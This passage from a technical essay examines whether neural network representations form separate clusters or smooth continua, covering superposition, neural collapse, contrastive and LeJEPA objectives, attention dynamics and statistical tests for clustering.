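The ReLU function replaces negative numbers with zero, and the bias b is a constant that the network learns for each output. Each column of W is the direction that stores one feature. The dot product of two columns determines how strongly one feature interferes with the other.

Suppose a layer with two dimensions stores five features, with directions 72° apart like the points of a regular pentagon. If the directions have length 1 and only the first feature is active, with value 1, the five numbers before the bias are 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31. The ReLU removes the negative interference without changing the first feature's output. The network can also remove the positive interference by making each direction about 1.2 times as long and setting every bias to about −0.45. The output is then exactly 1 for the first feature and 0 for the others.

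The bias also removes weak signals. With these settings, a feature with value x produces an output of 1.45x − 0.45, or zero if x is below 0.31. A value of 0.5 comes out as 0.28. Training would balance the two kinds of error, probably with a weaker bias.

This arrangement works only if features are rarely active together. If two features whose directions are 144° apart both have value 1, their outputs are both 0, and the absent feature between them gets an output of 0.45. If each feature is active 5% of the time, independently of the others, two or more are active together in only about 2% of inputs, so training may still produce this arrangement despite such errors.

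### All or nothing

Limited space also affects which features the network stores. For example, a network might have only one dimension for two features. Each feature is active 10% of the time, independently of the other, and its value when active is spread evenly between 0 and 1. An error in the second feature counts r times as much as an error in the first.

If the network stores only the first feature, its best output for the second is always the mean, 0.05, and the average squared error is 0.031r. It can instead store both features in opposite directions, with W = (1, −1) and no bias. The ReLU then recovers each feature exactly when the other is inactive. When both are active, each output is too low by the smaller of the two values, and the average squared error is 0.0017(1 + r). Storing both gives a lower error when r exceeds about 0.057.

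An intermediate solution, W = (1, −w) with w between 0 and 1, works poorly when w is small. At w = 0.1, the second output receives only a hundredth of the second feature's value, because w multiplies it once on the way in and again on the way out. When both features are active, the first output also loses a tenth of the second feature's value. With the best weights and biases, w stays at 0 until r reaches about 0.05, then jumps to roughly two-thirds.

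In the waterline model from the last section, a component shrinks gradually to zero. Here, the network either stores a feature fairly strongly or drops it. Elhage and colleagues found such abrupt changes in trained models when they varied the importance of features and how often those features were active. However, these changes are in the network's weights, and we would see them only by comparing networks trained on different data. They do not create a gap between one network's representations of different inputs.

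Elhage and colleagues found that in larger versions of the model, equally important features often formed regular shapes. Some formed pairs pointing in opposite directions along one dimension, while others formed triangles or pentagons in two dimensions or tetrahedra in three. These shapes keep the features in a group far apart, and groups in perpendicular dimensions do not interfere with each other.

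The corners of these shapes are directions for features, not clusters of inputs. In the pentagon, with each feature active 5% of the time, about 77% of inputs have no active feature and lie at the centre. Another 20% have one active feature. If its value is spread evenly between 0 and 1, these inputs lie along five unbroken lines from the centre. The features are usually off and can be strongly or weakly on, much like the dog's head in Bau's example.

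Clusters would appear at the five corners if an active feature always had the value 1, but then the gap would already be in the data. Interference is therefore a good reason to expect features that are usually off and directions that are far apart, but not several separate peaks.

### How far a concept should reach

Interference is harmful only if the network needs to tell features apart. Overlap is sometimes useful because it lets a network treat similar things alike. Nurisso, Fernando and colleagues (2026) analyse this trade-off in *Bound by Semanticity*.

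Suppose a network treats two stimuli, such as colours on a colour wheel, as similar if they lie within a certain distance of each other, and as completely dissimilar otherwise. Let b be the share of the wheel within this distance of a given colour. The network receives two random colours and a third, the probe. In an identification test, the probe is one of the two, and the network must pick which. It has to guess only if the other colour is also within range of the probe, so its accuracy is 1 − b/2. In a similarity test, the probe is a new colour, and the network must pick the closer of the two. It is always right if exactly one is within range and otherwise guesses, so its accuracy is ½ + b(1 − b).

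With b = 0.1, the network scores 95% on identification but only 59% on similarity. With b = 0.5, the best value for similarity, it scores 75% on both. Overlap reduces identification accuracy more when the network has to handle more stimuli at once. With ten colours instead of two, identification accuracy is 65% at b = 0.1 but only 20% at b = 0.5.

Nurisso and colleagues tested this in the model of Elhage and colleagues, without the bias, using 50 stimuli and 10 dimensions. When they trained the model only to reconstruct its input, it made its representations of the stimuli as dissimilar as it could. When they arranged the stimuli in a ring and trained the model to judge which were closest, it represented neighbouring stimuli similarly, and similarity fell roughly linearly with distance. Beyond a certain distance, the dot products became negative and the ReLU set them to zero. This distance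 shrank as training continued, so identification improved while similarity judgements became worse.

Narrowing the range of similarity does not break the ring into clusters, because small steps still connect the whole ring even if every colour resembles only its closest neighbours. The experiment also cannot show whether a network would divide a continuous ring, because the 50 stimuli were already separate inputs.

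The group looked for similar limits in larger networks by asking three language models which of two people was born closer to a given year. The models did worse as that year moved further from both birth dates. This pattern fits a similarity range limited to about 70 to 80 years, but the test measured the models' answers, not their representations. The group acknowledges that it has not yet shown the full trade-off in large models.

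An image network provides more direct evidence. Researchers trained a ResNet-50 to recognise bird species and to judge which species were more closely related in evolution. As they gave more weight to relatedness, the network became better at judging it and worse at telling species apart. The separation between a network's concepts therefore depends on its training task as well as on the interference between them.

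## What the training objective and the network's parts impose

Most image classifiers learn from a loss that rewards only the correct label. This alone can turn the representations into separate points, even if the photographs vary continuously. Other objectives reward representations that form a single smooth cloud. The network's parts, such as its activation functions and attention layers, may also favour one outcome or the other.

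### One point per class

In *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) trained 480 image classifiers of three designs on seven datasets. Each dataset had the same number of images in every class, and training continued long after the networks classified almost all the training images correctly.

During this late stage, the network's last layer changed in several ways that the researchers together call neural collapse. The representations of photographs in the same class converged to their average, the class mean. The class means, measured from the overall mean, became equal in length, and every pair formed the same angle. The final classifier has one weight vector for each class, and each vector came to point in the same direction as its class mean. By the end, the network chose the class whose mean was nearest to the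 photograph's representation.

The angle between any two class means is the widest that K equally spaced vectors can have, and its cosine is −1/(K−1). Two class means point in opposite directions, and three are 120° apart. For the ten classes of CIFAR-10, the angle is about 96°, with a cosine of −1/9.

The average cosine is poor evidence for this arrangement, however. Suppose K vectors all have length r and add up to zero, as they do when we measure them from their own mean. Then

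0 = |v₁ + … + v_K|² = Kr² + K(K−1)r² × (average cosine)

which makes the average cosine −1/(K−1) however the vectors are arranged. The four corners of a square give −1/3, just like the four corners of a tetrahedron. Abrahao (2026), in *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden*, uses this identity to withdraw some of his own earlier claims about language models. Papyan and colleagues had stronger evidence, because they also showed that the angles of the individual pairs became equal.

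### Why cross-entropy favours this arrangement

Mixon, Parshall and Pi (2020), in *Neural collapse with unconstrained features*, simplify the problem by ignoring the training images themselves and treating each image's last-layer representation h as a vector that training can set freely. This is meant to approximate a network flexible enough to give any training image any representation.

Let wₖ be the classifier's weight vector for class k. The cross-entropy loss for an image of class k is

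ln(1 + Σ_{j≠k} e^(−(wₖ − wⱼ)·h))

The quantity (wₖ − wⱼ)·h is the margin by which the score of the correct class k exceeds that of class j. Larger margins lower the loss, and longer vectors give larger margins. Weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, limits how long the vectors grow. In the simplified model, it becomes a penalty on the squared lengths of the w's and the h's.

Suppose two photographs of dogs have different representations, and we replace both with their average. For a fixed classifier, cross-entropy is a convex function of the representation h, so the average loss cannot rise, and the penalty on the squared length of h falls. All photographs of dogs should therefore have the same representation, h_dog, and the same goes for every other class.

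To see where the points should go, add up the margins over all pairs of classes. The total is

K Σₖ (wₖ − w̄)·hₖ

where w̄ is the average of the weight vectors. Moving all the w's by the same amount leaves the margins unchanged, so it is cheapest to have w̄ = 0. For a given total squared length, the sum is then largest when each hₖ is the same multiple of its own wₖ, and this is why the classifier and the class means line up.

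For a given sum of margins, the loss is also lowest when they are all equal. If hₖ = c wₖ, equal margins mean that |wₖ|² − wₖ·wⱼ is the same for every pair. Swapping k and j shows that all the vectors have the same length, so all the angles between them are equal too. Since the vectors add up to zero, the cosine of each angle must be −1/(K−1).

*A Geometric Analysis of Neural Collapse with Unconstrained Features* (2021) proves that arrangements of this kind are the only global minimisers. At every other point where the loss is flat, moving in some direction lowers it, so training in this model should not get stuck. *Geometric Analysis of Unconstrained Feature Models with d=K* (2024) notes that the best solutions under squared error show the same collapse, so cross-entropy is not essential.

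The number of points comes from the number of labels, and the argument holds whatever the photographs show. Random labels would produce the same points, and so would photographs of animals ranging smoothly from doglike to wolflike, as long as each training photograph had a definite label.

A real network has to compute h from the image, so it may not reach the ideal arrangement. Yang and colleagues merged the ten classes of CIFAR-10 into five labels and found that fine structure can survive within a label.

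New photographs also collapse less than the training set, as *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) shows for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The paper describes several settings in which more collapse on the training images went with worse performance on new data, although Papyan and colleagues saw performance on new images improve late in training. Some of the tightness is therefore specific to the training images, and a husky outside the training set could still fall between the dogs and the wolves.

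### Labels without points

Labels do not have to produce single points. Yu, Chan and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Diverse and Discriminative Representations*, designed an objective that spreads each class out. It uses the coding rate, an estimate of the information needed to store a set of vectors to within an error ε:

R = ½ ln det(I + (d/ε²)S)

Here d is the number of dimensions, and S is the average of hhᵀ over the vectors. The original measures the coding rate in bits. The objective is the coding rate of all the representations together minus the average coding rate of the separate classes. A high score requires classes that are compact compared with the whole.

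In an example with two equally common classes in four dimensions, every vector has length 1 and ε² = 0.5. If each class collapses to a single point and the two points are at right angles, the objective is 1.61 − 1.10 = 0.51. If each class instead spreads evenly over its own pair of dimensions, the objective is 2.20 − 1.61 = 0.59. Training maximizes the objective, so it favors spreading out. When Yu and colleagues trained a network with this objective on CIFAR-10, each class filled a subspace of more than ten dimensions.

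The classes still occupy different subspaces, but the variation within each class remains. So whether each class collapses to a point depends on the loss as well as the labels.

### Predicting the next word

A language model is also a classifier, with one class for each token that could come next. In *Linguistic Collapse* (2024), Robert Wu and Vardan Papyan looked for neural collapse in language models, which lack the usual conditions for it. Some tokens are far more common than others, models see most text only a few times, and the same context can have several reasonable continuations. There are also too many tokens for the class vectors to be at equal angles, because K such vectors need at least K−1 dimensions. A vocabulary of 256,000 tokens far exceeds the few thousand dimensions of a typical model. Wu and Papyan found that the models moved partway towards collapse, and further with scale,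 but never fully collapsed.

Abrahao argues that it cannot be completed. Suppose a model has to choose between "he" and "she", and the right probability of "he" is 0.9 in half the contexts and 0.1 in the rest. The model computes this probability as σ(u·h), where u is the difference between the output vectors of the two words. So u·h has to be about 2.2 in half the contexts and about −2.2 in the others. If h were the same point in every context, the model would give the same probability every time.

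His general result for a choice between two tokens is

average of |h − h̄|² ≥ 16 q̄(1 − q̄) I / |u|²

where h̄ is the average representation, q̄ is the average probability of the first token, and I is the information, in nats, that the context provides about the choice. In the example, I is 0.37 nats, so the variance of u·h has to be at least 1.5. The actual value is 4.8.

Abrahao tested the bound on 286 pairs of tokens in four models. It held every time, but the variance was typically 21 times the minimum. The proof covers only pairs of tokens, and the extension to larger groups is a conjecture.

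He also measured how much variation remains in 14 models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. He grouped the representations in the next-to-last layer by the token that came next, then grouped those tokens into ten categories. In all but GPT-2 XL, which had unusual geometry, 79–91% of the variance lay between contexts with the same next token and only 4–12% between categories. The shares showed no consistent trend with size, so there is little sign here that larger models are closer to full collapse.

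These shares do not show whether the contexts before a given token form clusters, because a large variance could come from one broad cloud or from many small groups.

Repeated training on contexts with only one possible continuation gives a different result. In *Structure Before Collapse*, Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis (2026) trained small transformers on artificial languages. In the simplest one, each of 800 inputs described a colour and a shape, and the correct output was one of eight labels, such as "red circle". The loss contained no information about which labels were similar. After 30 passes through the data, the representations of red circles were nevertheless closer to those of red squares than to those of blue squares. After 10,000 passes, this graded pattern had weakened, and the representations had moved towards eight equally distant groups, especially in the larger models.

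Real training has followed a different course. Abrahao tracked the Pythia models, a family whose developers published copies saved during training. The share of variance that lay between categories peaked at 15–21% within the first thousand steps and later fell to about 6%. In four of the six model sizes, it then rose again by a factor of 1.5 to 1.8. OLMo-2, a model from another family, showed a similar rise, fall and partial recovery. Language models therefore learn broad categories early, but nothing so far suggests that they are moving toward one point per token.

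### Smooth latents before a sharp choice

A language model's last step is to choose a token, and the borders between those choices are sharp. Wang measured this sharpness in four systems that turn continuous latents into text. Moving each latent just far enough to reach its nearest border changed 47–77% of the tokens, while random movements of the same size changed almost none.

Image decoders showed nothing like this unless they had to pick from a fixed list of codes. The actual errors of a few-step image generator did between 0.85 and 1.94 times as much damage as random errors of the same size. In an image decoder that picks from a fixed list, errors aimed at a border between codes did 42 times as much damage as random ones. The sharpness comes from the categorical choice, whether the output is text or images.

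Latents can have sharp borders without forming clusters. In ELF, one of the text systems, half the tokens lie within 5.6 units of their nearest border, an average of about 9% of tokens per unit of distance. Wang estimates 6.4% per unit right at the border. On average, then, the borders run through regions that are somewhat sparser but not empty. Individual pairs of tokens may still have a gap between them.

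Ordinary language models have borders at least as sharp, but they repeatedly pick a definite token and continue from it. When Wang removed this choice from a model called Dream but kept the random sampling, its perplexity, a measure of how implausible the text is, rose from 7.3 to 38.6. In these systems, the categorical output produces steps, but generation relies on the discreteness that comes from choosing a token.

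### Objectives that reward one smooth cloud

Networks can also learn without labels. In contrastive learning, the network sees two altered versions, or views, of each photograph, such as different crops. Its representations have length 1, so they lie on a sphere. For a photograph with representation x and a second view x⁺, a common loss is

−x·x⁺/τ + ln Σⱼ e^(x·xⱼ/τ)

where τ is a constant and the sum runs over x⁺ and the other photographs in the batch. The first term pulls the two views together, and the second pushes different photographs apart. Tongzhou Wang and Phillip Isola showed in *Understanding Contrastive Representation Learning through Alignment and Uniformity on the Hypersphere* (2020) that, with very many other photographs, the second term is lowest when the representations cover the sphere evenly. They call this property uniformity.

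They measure uniformity by the logarithm of the average of e^(−2|x − y|²) over pairs of representations, where lower is better. On a circle, two opposite clusters score −0.69, three evenly spaced clusters score −1.09, and an even spread scores −1.58. Ten evenly spaced clusters score within 0.0001 of the even spread. This measure therefore strongly penalizes a few large clusters but barely penalizes many small ones. On a sphere with more dimensions, coming this close would take many more clusters.

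LeJEPA (Balestriero and LeCun, 2025), a newer method, also brings the views of each image together, but it has a more explicit target. It adds a penalty, SIGReg, that pushes the representations towards an isotropic Gaussian, a bell-shaped cloud with the same spread in every direction. SIGReg projects a batch of representations onto random lines and compares each projection with a bell curve.

The reason given for spreading variance equally across directions is that the later tasks are unknown. Suppose someone fits a linear readout to the representations, with a penalty on large weights. For a typical penalty, the readout might keep a share v/(v + 0.2) of the true effect along a direction with variance v. If two directions both have variance 1, it keeps 83% of each effect. If the variances are 1.8 and 0.2, it keeps 90% of one and only 50% of the other. An equal spread therefore gives a better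 result in the worst case, where the task depends on the low-variance direction.

Balestriero and LeCun also prove that, without the penalty, unequal spread makes the readout's weights less certain. This argument is weaker than it may seem, because predictions for similar new images are, on average, equally uncertain whether the spread is equal or unequal.

The requirement for a bell shape, beyond equal spread, comes from the paper's analysis of methods that predict a value by averaging over nearby examples. If the density slopes, more of the neighbours lie on the denser side, which biases the average. For a given total variance, a Gaussian minimises the relevant measure of slope, the Fisher information. Two bell-shaped clusters centred at −0.9 and 0.9, each with standard deviation 0.44, have the same total variance as a standard bell curve but about 3.9 times its Fisher information, which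 raises the predicted squared error from this bias by the same factor.

The formula represents the steepness of the target by a single number. If the later task is to tell the two clusters apart, the target is flat inside each cluster and changes only in the gap, so clusters would help. The Gaussian is a cautious choice for someone who knows nothing about the task, but real tasks often follow natural groups.

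LeJEPA works well in practice. Balestriero and LeCun tested it on more than 60 network designs. A linear readout from their representations reached 79% accuracy on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in a thousand classes. Small networks trained with LeJEPA on a set of galaxy images did better on those images than larger systems trained on other data.

### When a smooth cloud recovers the world's latents

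A proof from May 2026 gives another reason for the Gaussian target. Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero, in *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, suppose that a few hidden variables z, such as an object's position and the lighting, determine each image. The variables are independent and Gaussian, and they change slightly between one view and the next:

z′ = ρz + √(1 − ρ²) η

where η is fresh Gaussian noise. The network never observes z. Suppose its representation has as many dimensions as z, follows a standard Gaussian distribution, and brings the two views as close together as possible. The authors prove that the representation must then equal z, apart from a rotation or reflection.

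Any distortion of z makes the two views harder to match. With ρ = 0.9, the correlation between views is 0.9 for a representation that is linear in z, 0.81 for a purely quadratic one, and 0.73 for a purely cubic one. If the network kept only the sign of z, which would create two clusters, the correlation would be 0.71. In this world, the matching term alone favours a continuum, provided that the representation's dimensions are uncorrelated and have equal variance.

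Conversely, the paper proves that in worlds with independent variables and additive noise, only Gaussian variables guarantee that the best such representation is linear in z. If a variable's distribution instead has two peaks and the variable moves in small steps, its most predictable function is nearly flat within each peak and changes quickly between them. Without the Gaussian target, matching views would sharpen clusters that already exist.

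In experiments, networks recovered up to 1,024 simulated Gaussian variables almost perfectly. But the proof's assumptions exclude many categories. For example, they exclude a yes-or-no variable that sometimes flips, because noise that turns 0 into 1 would also turn 1 into 2. The proof supports a smooth representation of quantities like position but doesn't cover categories like species.

Some training objectives may produce Gaussian representations without explicitly targeting that distribution. In the conference abstract *Mutual Information Estimators for Optimal Joint Embeddings*, Gulati, Ridout and Nemenman report that contrastive methods give jointly Gaussian representations of high-dimensional data under a broad range of conditions. They treat data with structured non-Gaussian latents as a separate case.

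### Categories inside one cloud

A smooth cloud of points can still contain categories, because a category can be a region of the cloud. In the earlier example, dogs and wolves were spread along a standard bell curve, and the border between them ran through its only peak.

The same method works for more categories. In nine dimensions, we can choose ten equally spaced directions from the center of a Gaussian cloud and assign each point to the closest direction. This divides the cloud into ten equal cones that meet at the center, where the points are densest.

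The disadvantage is that many examples lie near a border. If we add noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the dogs and wolves, about 3% of them cross to the wrong side. Two tight clusters at −1 and 1 would be ten standard deviations from the border, and practically no examples would cross. Clusters make a category more robust to noise, but the network can represent the category without them.

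### How Gaussian the representations really are

LeJEPA's accuracy on ImageNet does not prove that one smooth cloud can hold a thousand categories, because its representations may not form such a cloud. Das and Chaudhari (2026) showed in *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be* that SIGReg is a weak test of whether representations are Gaussian. They built batches of 256 representations that used only 48 of 64 dimensions and adjusted them to lower the SIGReg penalty. Every batch then scored as more Gaussian than real Gaussian samples. With only 32 dimensions in use, 90% of the batches still passed.

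This kind of test could also miss clusters. For example, a representation could have 1,000 clusters in 512 dimensions, with centres drawn from a Gaussian cloud and a standard deviation of 0.3 within each cluster. If the whole cloud has variance 1 in each dimension, two members of the same cluster are typically about 10 units apart and members of different clusters about 32, so the groups are very clear. Yet on any random line, the 1,000 bumps overlap into a nearly perfect bell curve, whose height is off by only about 5% near the centre. A batch of a few hundred images is too small to reveal that difference. A low penalty therefore does not rule out clusters, though an exact match on every line would.

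Das and Chaudhari also found that bringing views together conflicts with the Gaussian target. If all the views of image i have the same length ρᵢ, and Dᵢ measures how much their directions disagree, the matching loss is proportional to the sum of ρᵢ²Dᵢ. If a clear image has D = 0.1, an ambiguous one has D = 0.4, and one must have length 1 and the other length 2, the sum is 1.7 when the ambiguous image is longer and 0.8 when the clear one is. Ambiguous images therefore end up closer to the centre, whereas in an isotropic Gaussian length is independent of direction. They observed this pattern in photographs of black-footed ferrets, where atypical images had shorter representations.

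They then replaced SIGReg with penalties that control the lengths and the directions separately. On a hundred-class version of ImageNet, this raised accuracy from 78.9% to 81.0%. When they added a third penalty to make length and direction independent, as a Gaussian requires, accuracy fell to 80.0%. These gaps are small, but they suggest that a useful representation need not be exactly Gaussian. The experiments did not test whether the classes formed separate peaks.

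### Two versions of one activation function

Activation functions can also favour discrete representations. Most networks apply a function such as tanh, which maps any number to between −1 and 1, to each neuron separately. This makes the neurons' own axes special, since the function affects a vector differently depending on its direction. Bird (2025), in *Emergence of Quantised Representations Isolated to Anisotropic Functions*, compared this with a version that treats all directions alike:

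standard: f(x) = (tanh x₁, tanh x₂, …)

isotropic: f(x) = tanh(|x|) · x/|x|

The two functions are identical along any one neuron's axis but differ elsewhere. The standard version turns the vector (3, 1.5) into (0.995, 0.905), which rotates it from 27° to 42°, almost to the diagonal. The isotropic version shortens the vector to a length of just under 1 and leaves its direction at 27°. The standard function sends nearly all very large inputs to the corners of a square, while the isotropic one sends them all to a circle. In the last section, noise favoured the corners when the limit applied to each neuron and the circle when it applied to the length of the whole vector.

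Bird trained autoencoders, networks that learn to reconstruct their input, and changed only the activation function between them. He chose autoencoders because a classifier's labels could create clusters on their own. He also used versions of the networks' other parts that don't favor any direction. The representations tended to gather into approximately discrete groups with standard tanh, but stayed continuous with isotropic tanh, which treats all directions alike.

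This is some of the most direct evidence that a network's parts can break up a continuum, since the data and the task were the same. But the two functions also limit vector length differently. With n neurons, standard tanh allows vectors of length up to √n, while the isotropic version limits them to 1. A control with matched limits would test more clearly whether the special axes are responsible.

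Bird also found that more discrete representations had measurably higher reconstruction error. He describes this result as preliminary, and it is a correlation, so it does not show that the grouping caused the errors. A network could plausibly lose detail by rounding off continuous quantities, but a less accurate network might also form groups for some other reason.

The result may not apply directly to language models. In a transformer, functions of this kind act inside each layer's feed-forward part, which processes one token at a time. The layer then mixes their outputs using learned weights and adds them to the main representation, so the neurons' axes need not be special in that representation.

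### Tokens that attract each other

Attention is the part of a transformer that moves information between tokens. Geshkovski, Letrouit, Polyanskiy and Rigollet proved in *A mathematical perspective on transformers* (2023) that a simplified form of it makes tokens cluster. In their model, each token i is a vector xᵢ of length 1, and depth is continuous, so t plays the role of the layer number. The tokens move according to

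dxᵢ/dt = mᵢ − (xᵢ·mᵢ)xᵢ, with mᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢⱼxⱼ

The attention weights aᵢⱼ are proportional to e^(βxᵢ·xⱼ) and add up to 1 for each i. Each token therefore moves towards a weighted average of all the tokens, with more weight on those it resembles. The second term keeps the token's length at 1.

Suppose there are no more tokens than dimensions, and the tokens start in random directions. We can then always find a vector w that has a positive dot product with every token. Let c be the smallest of these dot products, and let i be the token that has it. Its rate of change is

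Σⱼ aᵢⱼ(w·xⱼ − c xᵢ·xⱼ) ≥ c Σⱼ aᵢⱼ(1 − xᵢ·xⱼ)

because no other token has a smaller dot product with w. The right-hand side is positive unless all the tokens coincide, so the smallest dot product keeps rising until they do. All the tokens end up at a single point.

The time tokens take to merge depends heavily on β. For two tokens at an angle θ, the angle shrinks at a rate of 2 sin θ/(1 + e^(β(1 − cos θ))). Going from 90° to 10° takes about 2.9 units of time when β = 1 and about 1,100 when β = 10. If one layer corresponds to one unit, a network with a few dozen layers would merge the tokens in the first case and barely move them in the second. Tokens that start close together still merge quickly. In *Dynamic metastability in the self-attention model* (2024), Geshkovski et al. proved that tokens can therefore stay in several separate clusters for a time that grows exponentially with β. These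 temporary clusters look more like distinct concepts than the single final point does.

The model's most important assumption is that each token contributes its own vector xⱼ to the average. In a real transformer, attention first multiplies xⱼ by a learned matrix, which differs between layers and between the attention heads in each layer. If that matrix reversed the sign of xⱼ, the two tokens in the example would move apart. The feed-forward parts, which the model leaves out, can also push apart tokens that are close but not identical.

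Other differences seem less serious. The proof only requires the attention weights to be positive, so the exact rule for computing them can vary. In most language models, a token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. In the simplified model, this restriction would fix the first token in place and draw the others towards it.

Even where the theorem applies, its clusters consist of tokens within one text, while a concept such as "dog" has to cover many texts. For example, two tokens on a circle that attract each other equally meet halfway between their starting points. If the starting points shift smoothly from text to text, so does the meeting point. Each text would then end in one tight cluster, but the clusters from many texts could fill the circle without a gap.

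## Testing for clusters without finding false ones

Most clustering methods return clusters whatever the data look like. If we ask for two groups of dog photographs, we get two groups, even if the photographs vary smoothly. To show that a network's representations form separate peaks, we also have to check that the same method gives a different result on a cloud of points without gaps.

### Cutting one hump in two

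The most common method is k-means. The researcher chooses a number of clusters, K, and the algorithm starts with K centres in random places. It assigns each point to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats these two steps until nothing changes. This lowers the average squared distance between the points and their centres, but not always to the lowest possible value.

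Suppose we run k-means with K = 2 on data from a single bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The best solution splits the data at 0. The positive half has a mean of σ√(2/π), or about 0.80σ, and the negative half has a mean of about −0.80σ. The variance left within the halves is σ² − (2/π)σ², so the two centres account for 2/π, or about 64%, of the variance, even though the data has no clusters.

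For any distribution that is symmetric about 0, a cut at 0 removes a share (E|x|)²/E[x²] of the variance. The table compares some examples.

| Data on a line | Peaks | Variance removed by two-means |
|---|---|---|
| One bell curve | 1 | 64% |
| Two equal bell curves, centres 2 standard deviations apart | 1 | 68% |
| Even spread | none (flat) | 75% |
| Two equal bell curves, 4 standard deviations apart | 2 | 81% |
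| Two equal bell curves, 6 standard deviations apart | 2 | 90% |

Two-means removes a larger share of the variance from an even spread than from two overlapping groups, so no fixed percentage separates clustered data from smooth data. The percentages are also much smaller in many dimensions. For a Gaussian cloud, two-means removes 2/π of the variance along the leading direction and nothing along the others. If the leading direction holds 10% of the total variance, two-means removes about 6% of the total.

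### Two classes under one peak

The opposite error is to conclude that there are no classes because there is only one peak. Two equal bell curves, as we saw with noisy activations, form two peaks only if their centres are more than two standard deviations apart. To see why, give them a standard deviation of 1 and centres at −a and a. The combined density is proportional to

f(x) = e^(−(x−a)²/2) + e^(−(x+a)²/2)

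and its curvature at the midpoint is 2(a² − 1)e^(−a²/2). The midpoint is a dip only if this is positive, which requires a > 1. When the centres are exactly two standard deviations apart, a border at the midpoint still puts 84% of the points in the right class.

A rare class has to be farther from the other class before a second peak appears. If it makes up 1% of the data, the two centres must be about 4.1 standard deviations apart. Most concepts are rare in ordinary text, so this case matters more for language models than the case of equal classes.

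Looking at one neuron at a time can also hide a gap between classes. Suppose two classes differ by only 0.2 standard deviations in each of 400 independent neurons. Each neuron shows a single peak. But the differences combine by Pythagoras' theorem, so the class centres are 0.2 × √400 = 4 standard deviations apart in the full space, and the density along the line between them has two clear peaks.

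### What the other methods assume

Researchers often use silhouette scores to choose K. For each point, let a be the average distance to the other points in its cluster and b the average distance to the points in the nearest other cluster. The point's silhouette is

s = (b − a)/max(a, b)

which approaches 1 when clusters are tight and far apart. *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions* (2025) uses this score to look for neurons that respond to several unrelated things. For each neuron, it runs k-means on a set of embeddings with two to five clusters and keeps the highest average silhouette.

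Such a score needs calibrating, because even the even spread has an average silhouette of 0.63 when we cut it in half. The score is also undefined for K = 1, where there is no other cluster to compare with. Picking the K with the best score therefore can't give one cluster as the answer unless we add a separate rule.

A Gaussian mixture model does allow that answer. It describes the density as a sum of K bell curves and adjusts their centres, widths and weights to make the data as probable as possible. Extra curves always improve the fit, so researchers often choose the K with the lowest Bayesian information criterion:

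BIC = p ln n − 2 ln L

Here p is the number of adjustable parameters, n is the number of points, and L is the probability density of the data under the fitted model.

BIC selects a number of bell curves, which may differ from the number of peaks in the density. In the overlapping groups at −0.8 and 0.8 from the discussion of prototypes, two curves fit better than one by about 0.003 nats per point but need three more parameters. BIC will usually select one curve with 1,000 points, because the improvement is too small to outweigh the penalty for those parameters, and two curves with 10,000 points. The data come from two groups in both cases, but their density has a single peak. When the data don't come from bell curves, BIC tends to use several curves to approximate one irregular hump, and more of them as the sample grows.

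Density-based methods look for crowded regions separated by sparser ones, which is closer to our definition of a cluster. HDBSCAN, a popular example, links points that are close together, then gradually shortens the distance allowed for a link, so that the groups break up. It keeps the groups that persist over a wide range of distances and labels the leftover points as noise. The user doesn't have to choose K, but still has to choose the smallest group that counts as a cluster. In a small sample, some clumps also arise by chance.

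Hartigan's dip test is the most direct way to test whether a distribution has more than one peak. It takes the curve showing the share of values below each point and finds the closest such curve that a distribution with at most one peak could produce. The dip is the largest vertical gap between the two curves. If the dip is larger than we would expect by chance in a sample from a uniform distribution, we reject a single peak.

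*Post-clustering difference testing* (2022) applies the dip test after clustering. It uses only the points in two of the clusters and tests whether one variable forms a continuum between them. If k-means has split a single bell curve in two, the combined points have one peak, and the test usually treats them as one group.

The dip test works on one number at a time, so we have to choose a direction and project the points onto it, and the result can mislead us. If points are spread evenly around a circle, their projections onto any line through the centre are densest at the two ends. The dip test would correctly find two peaks along that line, even though the circle has no gap.

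Other tests extend the idea to many dimensions. *A Multivariate Unimodality Test Harnessing the Dip Statistic of Mahalanobis Distances* (2023) projects the data in random directions and applies the dip test to distances between points, adjusted for the spread in each direction. In ten runs on single Gaussians in two and three dimensions, the test found no false clusters, and it detected the clusters in two standard artificial examples every time. Results on real data were less clear. For images of a single handwritten digit, the test consistently found one peak for 0, 2, 3, 4, 7 and 8, while a competing method, the folding test, found several peaks in each.

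Plots made with t-SNE or UMAP are weaker evidence than any of these tests. Both methods identify each point's close neighbours, using a distance scale that adapts to the local density, and then arrange the points on a page so that neighbours stay together. Adapting the scale removes much of the information about density. A separate group in such a plot may be a real cluster or a piece of a continuum that the layout has split from the rest, and the size of the gap around it means little. Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026) warn in *Towards Spectroscopy* that UMAP can show misleading clusters when it considers too few neighbours, and they base none of their claims on the plots alone.

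### Comparing with data that have no clusters

Since every score depends on the shape of the cloud, the most useful control is an artificial cloud with a similar shape and no clusters. The usual choice is a Gaussian surrogate, which has as many points as the real data, drawn from a Gaussian with the same mean and covariance. The researcher runs the whole analysis on the surrogate, including the choice of K, and repeats this with perhaps a thousand newly drawn surrogates. If the real score exceeds nearly all the surrogate scores, a single Gaussian does not explain it.

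*A Null Model for Mapper Subtype Claims* (2026) proposes this control for Mapper, a method that summarises a cloud of points as a network. The paper describes the Gaussian as the most conservative reference but acknowledges that the test can be miscalibrated for other distributions with one peak. The second point seems more important, because with enough points an even spread would easily score higher than its Gaussian surrogate (75% to 64% in the two-means example) without having any clusters. A higher score than the surrogate's shows only that the data are not Gaussian, so we still need a test for gaps.

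*Non-Parametric Cluster Significance Testing with Reference to a Unimodal Null Distribution* (2016) uses a reference that fits the data more closely. The method smooths each variable's distribution just enough to leave one peak, draws new points from the result and gives them the covariance of the original data. For evenly spread data, the reference would be roughly even too, which removes much of the false advantage.

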